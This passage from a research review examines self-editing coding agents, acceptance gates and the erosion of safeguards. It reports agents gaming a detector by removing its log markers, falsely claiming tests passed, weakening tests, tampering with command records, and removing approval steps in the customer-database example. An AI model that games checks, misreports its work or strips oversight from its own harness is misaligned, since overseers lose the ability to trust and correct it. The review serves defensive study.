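where the weight depends on the type of connection and the confidence on how reliable the link is. A test that directly checks the changed code has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, so it scores 0.965. One that only imports the changed file has a weight of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.45, and scores 0.485.

Alonso and colleagues tested the tool on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a small model running on a home computer. They also tried telling the agent to write tests first without listing which existing tests to check.

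| | No help | Told to write tests first | Given the test list as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with no patch | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 of 86 | 25 of 75 | 25 of 74 |

The share of broken tests fell by 70% with the list, but the share of patches that broke something did not fall. Two tasks account for 402 of the 562 tests broken without the list. In one, the unaided agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the list broke 12. In the other, the unaided agent broke all 80 and the agent with the list submitted nothing. Without those two tasks, the rates are 1.8% and 1.7%, so the trial gives little evidence of a benefit beyond them. Preventing a patch that breaks every test is valuable, but two cases are too few to establish that the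 tool does so reliably.

However, the list also increased the number of empty patches from 14 to 26. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent held back when the list indicated a risk. That may be sensible, but it leaves the bug in place. In a second trial, with another model and 25 tasks, the list reduced empty patches from 15 to 8. No patch in that trial broke an existing test, with or without the list.

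*Synapse* (2026) describes a stricter standard from research on test selection, where a selection is "safe" only if it leaves out no test whose result the change could affect. If a program always behaves the same way on the same input, a tester can meet this standard by recording which code each test runs and selecting every test that runs the changed code. TDAD's selection is not safe in this sense because it relies on names and on reading the code, so it can miss connections that arise only when the program runs. It is better used for quick feedback while the agent works, with the full test suite run before anyone accepts the patch. That suite should include the tests from earlier repairs, which Pan and colleagues recommend rerunning after every change.

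### How small risks add up

Even a full test suite leaves some chance that a repair makes an unwanted change nobody detects. If that chance is p for each repair and the repairs are independent, the chance of at least one such change after n repairs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 2%, each repair has a 98% chance of introducing no undetected change. The chance that none of ten repairs introduces one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one undetected change is about 18%.

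| Repairs | Chance of at least one undetected change | Average number of such changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 87% | 2 |

The 2% is only an illustration. The SWE-bench patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected suggest that about 4% of patches that pass the benchmark's tests fix the issue but break something unrelated. The projects' full test suites would catch some of these. At 4%, the chance that at least one of 50 repairs breaks something unrelated is 87%.

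Repairs may fail to be independent in several ways. One is that risk varies between projects, since some have much better tests than others. If half of all projects had no risk and the other half, with weaker tests, had a 4% risk per repair, the average would still be 2%, but the cumulative risk for a randomly chosen project after 50 repairs would be 43%, not 64%. For a project with weaker tests, it would be higher than 64%.

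One unwanted change can lead to others, as when the agent copied its faulty way of splitting text. This raises the average number of unwanted changes but doesn't affect the chance of at least one, which depends only on whether a first one occurs. A later repair may also happen to remove an earlier unwanted change, so the formula gives the chance that one occurred at some point, not that one is still there. The same arithmetic applies when an agent repeatedly edits the safeguards in its own harness.

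If a team compares each version only with the one before it, it has a single chance to notice each change. It can get another by keeping an older trusted version and periodically running it and the current program on the same inputs. In the customer export, this would reveal the 40 missing customers with one-letter names, however many repairs had followed. The comparison will also list every change people asked for, so someone has to check the differences against all the requests made since the older version. The team should finish this check before replacing the older version with a newer one, because later comparisons would not reveal any drift the newer one already contained.

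## Agents that edit their own code, prompts and tools

The arithmetic of repeated repairs depends on each new change facing the same checks as the last one. Those checks can change when a coding agent repairs its own harness, because the harness contains the tests the agent runs, the logs it keeps and the instructions it follows. Unlike a bad patch to the customer export, a bad patch to the harness can change how the agent notices, judges and fixes later faults, including any that the patch itself introduced.

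*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a permission check is part of an agent that can edit itself, the check becomes one more component for the agent to optimise instead of a fixed limit on what the agent does.

### What an agent can edit

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a harness into eight components and notes that leading coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and settings. The table below adapts this division and adds the routine that makes these edits.

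| Part | Its normal job | What an edit can silently change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | Guide the agent on every task | Which of the user's requirements the agent still follows |
| Memory | Carries lessons from earlier tasks | Which past results the agent treats as rules |
| Skills (stored procedures) | Repeat steps that worked before | Which situations the agent uses a procedure in |
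| Tool code | Turns the model's output into actions | What happens when the agent runs a familiar command |
| Permissions | Set which actions need approval | What the agent may do without asking |
| Tests and logs | Show whether the work succeeded | Which faults anyone can see |
| Editing routine | Proposes and makes changes to the agent | How the agent makes every later edit |

An edit can weaken a rule without changing its wording. Suppose the permission system blocks an agent from deleting files until a person approves, and the agent moves that rule into its written instructions to keep all the rules in one place. The agent can now delete files without approval, because nothing outside the model enforces those instructions.

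An agent's memory can cause harm even when every entry is true. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), traces how information gains authority as an agent reuses it: an observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, then a rule that controls a tool. For example, an agent printing address labels might correctly note that it should leave out customers without names. If it later applies that note when making a backup, the backup will be missing those customers.

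*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes self-editing agents that mistake a random error for a sign that a rule is missing, then add one without removing old ones. The instruction file keeps growing, and the agent starts to drop constraints the user set. The paper also cites audits in which agents often weakened tests, suppressed error codes or edited scoring scripts when they had write access to those files.

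### The Gödel machine

In theory, a program could avoid harmful self-edits by proving that each one is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program of this kind. It has a part that solves problems and a part that searches for proofs, and it can rewrite both. Its designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's initial code and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

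u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where s is the machine's state, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's life.

The machine improves itself in three steps:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would change some of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running this program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
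3. If it finds a proof, it runs the program, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search for a better one. From this, he proves that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the initial search method.

The machine has to skip any rewrite that it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and some of these may be statements that a particular rewrite is useful. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

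A proof that a rewrite is an improvement shows only that it is better by the machine's current goal. If the utility function counts exports that finish without a crash, a rewrite that skips customers with no name can be provably better. The proof removes the uncertainty of testing a limited set of inputs, but it does not protect behaviour that the goal leaves out.

### Replacing the proof with a score

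No one can write axioms that predict how a language model will respond to a new tool or prompt. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. The system described in the paper therefore evaluates each change on a benchmark.

A benchmark score is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only the tasks the agent attempted, rather than every situation the axioms describe, and it varies by chance. It also measures only how well the agent performs now, whereas a proof accounts for how a rewrite affects all later rewrites. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, since its harness is code.

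The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, which at first holds one simple agent with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes an improvement to itself.
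3. It writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest agents then attempt another 140.
5. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

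After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models did not change, so the gains came from the harness. Keeping weaker agents helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents.

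The only ability an agent must keep to enter the archive is editing code. An edit that damaged anything else would count against the agent only if it lowered the benchmark score.

### The experiment on invented tool calls

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the system to fix false reports of tool use. When its conversation history grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run them.

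To detect imitated tool calls, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. A detector then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could score up to 1 point for avoiding imitation and, if it managed that, up to 1 more for using tools whenever it called the model. The researchers ran the loop for 150 rounds.

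Agents in one line of descent made real progress. They first improved the logging so that they could recognise invented tool calls, then tried fixes such as deleting the invented text when no tool had run. The best of these agents scored 1.67 out of 2.

Another line of agents reached the perfect score of 2 after two edits. With the second edit, the agent stopped writing the markers and recorded tool calls in a different format, although the instructions said not to change the markers. The detector then found nothing, so the score rose without a repair, as it does when an agent special-cases a test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the agent had not solved the underlying problem, and the saved diff showed which lines of code it had removed.

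The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and report that agents gamed the score more often when they could read that code. Hiding it did not prevent this case, because the detector relied on a log written by the program it was judging. GenProg's php patches could spoil their own test results for the same reason. This is a single case, so it does not show how often self-editing agents disable a check, but a system that chose agents by score alone would have ranked the false repair above the real one.

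### The Gödel Agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot change the process that picks parents and maintains the archive. An earlier system, *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), had fewer limits. It let an agent rewrite, while running, both its method for solving problems and its routine for improving that method.

"Gödel Agent" reports 100 trials of a self-modifying agent on mathematics problems in several languages. In 92% of trials, performance fell at some point and then usually recovered. The agent ended up worse than it started in 14% of trials, and 4% of trials stopped unexpectedly, typically after the agent had edited its improvement routine and so could not repair the damage. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the experiments used GPT-3.5 for testing and current models make far fewer coding errors.

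In the same study, the agent scored 64.2% on these problems when it used GPT-3.5 and was restricted in what it could do, compared with 28.0% for the simple prompting method it started from. Without the restrictions it scored 90.6%, mainly because it had begun asking stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. That was a reasonable way to raise the score, but someone who had chosen GPT-3.5 for its price, or to control where their data went, would have lost that benefit, which the score did not measure.

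### Measured changes in safety

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, even when nobody attacks them or asks them to change their safety rules. In two of the experiments, only the material around the language model changed.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and summarised the strategies that helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

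In the workflow experiment, a tool called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for the best sequence of steps for solving short programming tasks with another model, Qwen2.5-72B. It started with a single step that wrote an answer. The version it selected wrote three answers separately and then chose one.

| Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
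| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Nothing in the new workflow mentions safety. The selection step preferred detailed answers, so it could choose a working harmful program over a harmless imitation of one. Refusals may also have dropped simply because the workflow chose among three attempts. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the selection step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or about 5% of the time (0.363³). Attempts at the same request are not independent, so this is a rough illustration, but it shows how a change meant to improve answers can remove most refusals.

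The memory experiment compared an empty memory with one full of coding strategies, so it doesn't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long text about coding would have done the same.

In a second memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases of ordinary service work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of past actions and how well they had gone, then a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, followed the history against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, the model reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, the models gave no unsafe responses. But the researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often an agent's own experience would mislead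 it.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built its own memory. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. The agent then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60, its safety score had collapsed. A check every few months could easily miss a change this sudden.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares a memory built in advance with one that grows during use. The model's parameters stay fixed in both cases, so any drift must come from how the agent builds and uses its memory. Chen and colleagues cite research in which experience from harmless tasks reduced safety in agents that browse the web or act in physical settings.

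Shao and colleagues tested agents that write their own tools on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task led the agent to write a tool, for example one that unpacks an archive. The second required similar but riskier work, such as unpacking an archive with a file path designed to write outside the chosen folder, as in the plexus-utils case. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, with rates from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the others the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

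That average may include unsafe results that the agent would also have produced by writing new code for the second task, so it doesn't measure how much harm reusing tools added. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so its own result deserves some caution.

Agents were worse at rejecting bad tools from elsewhere. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. The refusal rate rose to 69% with an instruction to check for safety first.

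### When the surroundings change

Code that was safe when the agent wrote it can also become unsafe later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit parts of an agent to make them more efficient. The original program checked a user's permission before every protected action. One optimised version passed every test, but it stored the result of the check and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed.

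After four rounds, the researchers introduced a new rule under which a permission could depend on a grant held elsewhere. Someone could revoke the permission without changing the token's version number, and the optimised program would keep acting as if the user still had it. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 performed unauthorised actions under rules of this kind. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original program was correct every time. As in the CronTab case, no test could have distinguished the two versions when the edit was made, because the difference depended on something that did not exist yet.

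Some of the unsafe programs then stayed in use because of their old scores. In 48 further runs, the researchers used selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, both of which rank programs by stored results. In 22 runs, an unsafe program remained the top choice although the archive contained a correct one. When the researchers reran the tests under the new rules, the code chose a correct program in all 48 runs, though extra tests with new combinations of events still found three unsafe programs.

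The success of a repair also depends on which version of the code the model edits. The researchers took 42 failed programs and let the models that produced them attempt repairs. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed code, compared with one when they edited the original program. The difference was much smaller with stronger models.

### Three reasonable edits

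Gertler and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval step for that tool. The full loss of control may not be visible in any single edit. They call this pattern "progressive envelope degradation".

The customer export shows how it could happen. Suppose an agent maintains the company's database of 10,000 customers and can edit its own harness. Over several weeks, it makes three changes:

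1. A test fails whenever an export has fewer records than the previous day's. It keeps raising false alarms because a few customers close their accounts each day. The agent changes it to allow a drop of up to 5%.
2. A tool lists duplicate records for staff to merge by hand. The agent gives it write access so that it can merge them itself.
3. Each merge needs a person's approval. Staff have approved the last 200 without changing any, so the agent removes the step.

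Each change has a good reason, and a reviewer who saw only one of them might well approve it. Then the tool processes the 300 customers with empty name fields, treats them as duplicates of one another, and merges them into one record, leaving 9,701 customers in the database. The next export is 2.99% smaller than the last, a small enough drop for the test to pass.

| Edits in force | What happens to the faulty merge |
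|---|---|
| Test relaxed | The tool lists 300 false duplicates, and staff can see the mistake |
| Test relaxed, write access given | A person receives a request to merge 300 customers and can refuse |
| Write access given, approval removed | The records are gone, but the next export fails its test |
| All three | The records are gone and nothing raises an alarm |

A day later, the test will compare new exports with one that already lacks the 299 customers, so it can never detect the loss. Someone reviewing the third edit would probably look at the approval history, which supports the change, and would have no reason to check a test the agent had relaxed weeks before. *Masked Erosion* (2026) cites research showing that harness updates can be safe individually and unsafe together, which is a problem for any acceptance gate that evaluates one edit at a time.

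Gertler and colleagues propose keeping a record of every important change to a harness, including who asked for it and who authorised it, in a place the agent can't write to. Someone must also compare the record with the settings actually in force, because an agent that can disable an approval step might also leave that change out of the record.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a partial real-world parallel to agents editing their own code. An independent investigation found that agents under evaluation had shared ways to make recorded commands differ from the commands they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some of this, all of it small in scale. The agents were interfering with records, and there is no evidence that they were improving themselves.

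### Whether to allow self-repair

The main argument for letting agents edit themselves is that the harness strongly affects what a model can do, and agents have become good at improving it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can learn from two attempts at once, such as its own failure and another agent's success on the same task. Self-editing raised the Polyglot score of a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

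Such gains carry over to other work to varying degrees. The agent that Zhang, Hu and colleagues evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. Part of this gap is sensible specialisation, since SWE-bench tasks often involve several files and most Polyglot tasks involve one.

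Self-repair might also reduce the damage an agent does to the software it works on. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could change a file only by overwriting the whole file. One of its descendants added a command that replaces a specific piece of text and makes no change if that text appears more than once. Nobody measured the effect on behaviour drift, but an agent that replaces one line has fewer chances to lose unrelated code than one that rewrites the file.

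Making a program cheaper to run does not always make it less safe. In the main experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, programs that had to pass the full set of tests after every edit ended up fully correct and cost over 43% less to run on average. That figure excludes the cost of the tests, which could exceed the savings if the agent uses the program only briefly.

The case against self-editing agents is that coding benchmarks do not reward them for refusing harmful requests, keeping honest logs or asking before they delete something, so selecting for the score does nothing to preserve these behaviours. Shao and colleagues found that cautionary prompts recovered only part of the safety that agents had lost. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no harmful behaviour from their agents, which ran in isolation under time limits, but they warn that repeated self-editing could amplify the effects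 of such gaps in the benchmark from one generation to the next.

The evidence supports giving agents more freedom to edit some parts of a harness than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from better editing tools and workflows, while the process for choosing agents stayed fixed. These gains are no reason to let an agent edit its own permissions, logs or tests. But protecting those parts is not enough. AFlow only added steps to the workflow, and the resulting agent still refused far fewer harmful requests. Anyone who allows such edits needs to rerun the safety tests after every change, even one that seems unrelated to safety.

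## Deciding whether to accept an agent's change to itself

Rerunning safety tests after a self-edit helps only if a bad result can block the edit. An acceptance gate is the rule for deciding whether a self-editing agent keeps a change. The usual gate, called a greedy gate, runs the old and new versions of the harness on a batch of tasks and keeps the new version if it solves more tasks.

A greedy gate can keep an edit that scored higher only by luck. It can also let an agent delete a safeguard whose loss makes no measurable difference yet, because another safeguard still prevents the harm. Better statistics reduce the number of lucky edits the gate keeps but do much less to protect safeguards.

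### Lucky edits

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often edits pass a test by luck. A separate language model proposed edits to the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models, and a greedy gate scored every edit on the same 40 questions. Another 120 questions showed whether the accepted edits had helped. When the proposals included one real improvement, 30% to 42% of accepted edits did not help. When the proposals included none, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run.

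ZayxShawn's proposed alternative works like a series of bets. It compares the two versions question by question and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The gate starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right and by 0.5 whenever only the old version is right, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, but a single loss raises the number of wins needed to ten. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. That limit applies to each decision separately, so the gate could still accept as many as five bad edits, on average, from a hundred useless proposals.

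Comparing versions task by task also exposes damage that an average hides. An edit that fixes eleven tasks and breaks ten raises the total by one, and a greedy gate accepts it. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that in the worst case greedy gates broke 42.8% of the tasks an agent could already solve. Their own gate counts the wins w and losses ℓ and accepts an edit only if

w − λℓ > 0,

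where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for one loss. The result must also pass a significance test, and the losses must stay below a set share of the tasks the agent already solved. This gate lowered the rate of broken tasks in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark and matched the greedy gate in the other.

It is less clear that stricter gates produce better agents. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying text and solving maths problems. When a greedy gate used 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on 600 tasks the gate had not used. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. But none of the stricter gates in their main experiment did reliably better than the greedy one over whole runs. On one kind of task, using a standard significance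 test lost 7 points of improvement with a small model and 12 with a larger one, because the test also rejected helpful edits.

Hu and Tang recommend reporting progress by scoring the first and current versions on 64 tasks that the gate never uses. This removes the exaggeration on average, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. Their experiments covered only instructions, not agents that edit code.

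### Safeguards that back each other up

All these gates measure how the new harness behaves now. A harness often has several overlapping protections against the same harm, and its current behaviour does not show how many of them could fail before the harm occurs. In the customer-database example, somebody would have noticed the faulty merge if the agent had made only two of its three edits.

*Masked Erosion*, a study by Hau-Sing So, Daixian Liu and Weicai Long, gives a way to measure this. The researchers call a harness protected if it causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, which are tasks designed to lead the agent into a particular harm. The margin of a protected harness is the smallest number of safeguards whose deletion would leave it unprotected:

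m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T, h(T′) > 0.05 }.

T is the set of safeguards in the harness, T′ is the set that remains after some are deleted, |T \ T′| is the number of safeguards deleted, and h(T′) is the harm rate with only T′ in place. A deletion is masked if the harness is protected both before and after it. The customer database started with a margin of 3 against an unnoticed loss of records, and the first two edits were masked.

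Measuring the margin requires testing versions of the harness that nobody intends to use. The researchers built two environments, each with four written safeguards, and measured the harm in each environment under all 16 combinations of its safeguards.

In the first environment, AppWorld, an agent runs errands in simulated apps, using notes that contain login details. In a trap task, the note for the relevant app holds another user's working login. There are four safeguards:

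- **Owner labels:** each note names the person it belongs to.
- **Matching rule:** the agent may use a login from the notes only if it matches the requester's own.
- **Account check:** after logging in, the agent must confirm that the account is the requester's.
- **General rule:** the agent must use only the requester's logins and never act on another person's account.

The second environment, OpsSim, simulates an operations service in which an agent clears out old entries. The trap is a suggestion in the notes that, if followed, would also delete an entry still in use. The safeguards are instructions to stay within the request, ask the owner before deleting anything, use administrator rights only when needed, and do a trial run before any broad deletion.

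With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the study's main model, the AppWorld agent misused another person's login in 69% of trap tasks when it had no safeguards and in none when it had all four. Either the owner labels or the matching rule was enough alone. Deleting both left misuse at 5.8%, just over the limit, so the full harness had a margin of 2. (That figure depends on how the researchers counted harm. Their audit treated the account check itself as misuse when the agent had logged in as the wrong person. Without those cases, the margin would be 3.)

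The researchers then ran 411 improvement loops with ten different gates. In 393 of these, they supplied the edits themselves, proposing to delete one randomly chosen safeguard each round. After eight rounds in AppWorld with DeepSeek, the greedy gate had left five of six harnesses unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards at all. A gate that used a significance test on paired results left all six protected.

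They also tried a variant of the rule in *Self-Harness* (2026), which accepts an edit if it improves performance without unacceptable regressions on held-out tasks. The variant split each batch in two and required the new harness to do better on one half and no worse on the other. Two of the variant's six harnesses ended up unprotected. The original rule uses repeated measurements, so it may do better.

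### Why a small audit misses the loss

One obvious improvement is to have the gate check for harm as well as success. But a batch drawn from ordinary work contains few opportunities for harm. In most of these experiments, a batch had 40 tasks, of which about four were traps. After a masked deletion, the new harness causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, so the chance that an audit of four independent traps detects any harm is at most

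1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ = 0.185, or about 19%.

A gate that runs only four trap tasks would usually miss new harm. In AppWorld, masked deletions caused new harm in about 1.6% of trap tasks, which four tasks would detect about 6% of the time. To detect an increase of 0.8 percentage points 80% of the time, a gate would need about 200 trap tasks for every decision.

Even a perfect measurement would not solve the problem, because the new harness really is within the 5% limit and a gate that enforces only that limit has to accept it.

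In one AppWorld loop, the gate audited every trap task in its batches and rejected any edit that caused new harm. It detected no new harm when the loop proposed deleting the account check, then the owner labels, then the general rule, and it accepted each deletion. It then rejected five proposals in a row to delete the matching rule, the only safeguard left. The final harness misused a login in 1 of 40 fresh trap runs, so it still counted as protected, but its margin had fallen from 2 to 1.

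### How a larger batch can delete more safeguards

Safeguards often cost something. An agent that must ask permission may run out of time, so deleting the rule can raise its score. Let the gain be the increase in the share of tasks solved after a deletion, and let n be the number of tasks in the batch. For each task, record 1 if only the new harness solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise, and let σ be the standard deviation of these numbers. The strength of the evidence for the deletion is then about

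z = gain × √n / σ.

A greedy gate accepts the deletion with probability of about Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve below z. A significance test at the 5% level accepts it with probability of about Φ(z − 1.645).

If the deletion has no effect on success, z is 0, and the formulas give a 50% chance that the greedy gate accepts it and a 5% chance that the significance test does. Greedy gates do a little better in practice because they reject ties. The test therefore works well for safeguards that don't reduce success, which is why it kept all six AppWorld harnesses protected.

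Now suppose that deleting a safeguard changes 18% of all tasks from failed to solved and 8% from solved to failed. The gain is 0.10, and σ is √(0.26 − 0.10²) = 0.5.

| Tasks in the batch | z | Greedy gate accepts | Significance test accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 81% | 23% |
| 40 | 1.26 | 90% | 35% |
| 120 | 2.19 | 99% | 71% |

Increasing the batch from 20 to 120 tasks triples the chance that the significance test accepts the deletion. The test is working as intended, because the deletion does help the agent complete more tasks and a larger batch provides better evidence of that. But task success does not measure the protection a backup safeguard provides. Chen and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that evidence of an update's usefulness is not permission to reuse it more widely.

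The researchers tested the effect of batch size in OpsSim. They made the owner fail to answer some requests, so the rule about asking first made the agent fail a known share of its tasks. This was the only safeguard that was enough on its own for DeepSeek. When the rule lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, significance tests on 20-task batches protected all six harnesses, while tests on 40-task batches protected none.

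A simulation the researchers had fixed beforehand predicted that protection would usually fail once the rule lowered the score by about 20 points with 20 tasks, 9 with 40 and 3 with 120. The 120-task runs matched this prediction: protection failed in five of six harnesses when the rule lowered the score by only 3 points. That result is less secure than the others because the researchers had only 60 tasks of each kind, so the large batches contained repeats. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 deletions accepted in those runs.

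Stricter statistical tests do not remove the problem. In simulations of 200 rounds, a betting test like the one in *PACE* reduced the chance of an unprotected AppWorld harness from 79% to 12%. In a version of OpsSim where the safeguards were costly, it reduced the chance only from 84% to 80%.

### When someone changes the model

A lost safeguard starts to matter when the remaining ones stop working, which can happen if an operator moves the harness to a cheaper model. To test this, the researchers reran the final AppWorld harnesses with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model than the one that had shaped them.

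| Safeguards left | Margin under DeepSeek | Misuse under DeepSeek | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels and matching rule | 2 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Owner labels and general rule | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels only | 1 | 0% | 22.5% |
| Matching rule only | 1 | 2.5% | 57.5% |
| None | 0 | 47.5% | 60% |

The harness with only the matching rule had passed every audit in its loop, but its misuse rate rose from 2.5% to 57.5%, almost as high as with no safeguards. DeepSeek could rely on either the owner labels or the matching rule, but Qwen3-30B mainly needed the labels. Harnesses that kept the labels and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs.

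Margin is a rough guide. Three of the harnesses in the table have a margin of 1, yet their misuse rates under Qwen3-30B range from 0% to 57.5%. Margin counts all safeguards equally, and its value depends on the model used to measure it.

The danger was also specific to weak models. Qwen3-30B completed only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the harness with only the matching rule led to misuse in at most 5% of runs.

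### Edits that the agents chose

The planted deletions show how gates handle edits that weaken safeguards, but not how often agents would propose such edits themselves. In 18 loops, the researchers let DeepSeek rewrite the AppWorld harness freely and asked it to make the harness cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often added exceptions. One proposed edit required the account check only when the agent was unsure who owned the login. When the account check was the only safeguard, the agent misused logins in 38% of trap runs with the original version and 63% with the rewritten one, because it now checked only when it already had doubts.

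The gates accepted ten edits to the safety text in these loops, seven of which relaxed a check. Together, the ten edits raised success on fresh tasks by 7.5 points, so the gates were not just keeping lucky edits.

The researchers also ran GEPA, a published tool that improves an agent's instructions by having a model study its failures. They used it unmodified and scored its edits on task success alone. In all three runs, the final harness kept the written credential rules word for word and caused no harm with DeepSeek. But in two of them, GEPA had turned the template for the notes into an instruction to log in with whatever details the note contained. With Qwen3-30B, those two harnesses misused logins in 2 of 40 runs and 5 of 40, compared with none of 80 for the original.

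GEPA had added an instruction that conflicted with the credential rules, without deleting any safeguard. DeepSeek still followed the rules, but Qwen3-30B sometimes followed the new instruction. A language model that the researchers used to flag weakened safeguards missed the change. Of the 17 proposed rewrites of the credential rules that it did flag, only two relaxed a check. Three runs with a handful of harmful cases are too few to estimate how often such harm occurs.

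The study as a whole also warrants caution because it covers only two environments, with one kind of harm in each, and does not measure how often deployed agents lose safeguards. Some strong models also avoid such harms without written rules. For example, removing the policy on identity checks and confirmation in a customer-service benchmark barely changed DeepSeek's behaviour.

The researchers registered 177 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 predictions behind the main claims, 7 held. Three fell short of the registered threshold but pointed in the expected direction, two effects were stronger than predicted, and two gates that checked for harm did worse than expected. The link between batch size and lost safeguards is among the better-supported results, because it follows from the formula and the researchers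 fixed its predictions in advance.

### What each remedy protects

The AppWorld loops with planted deletions allow a direct comparison of several gates. Each table row covers six loops with DeepSeek. The original harness solved 40% of ordinary tasks.

| Gate | Extra trap runs | Harnesses left unprotected | Average margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
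| Greedy | none | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, rejecting any new harm in the batch | none | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
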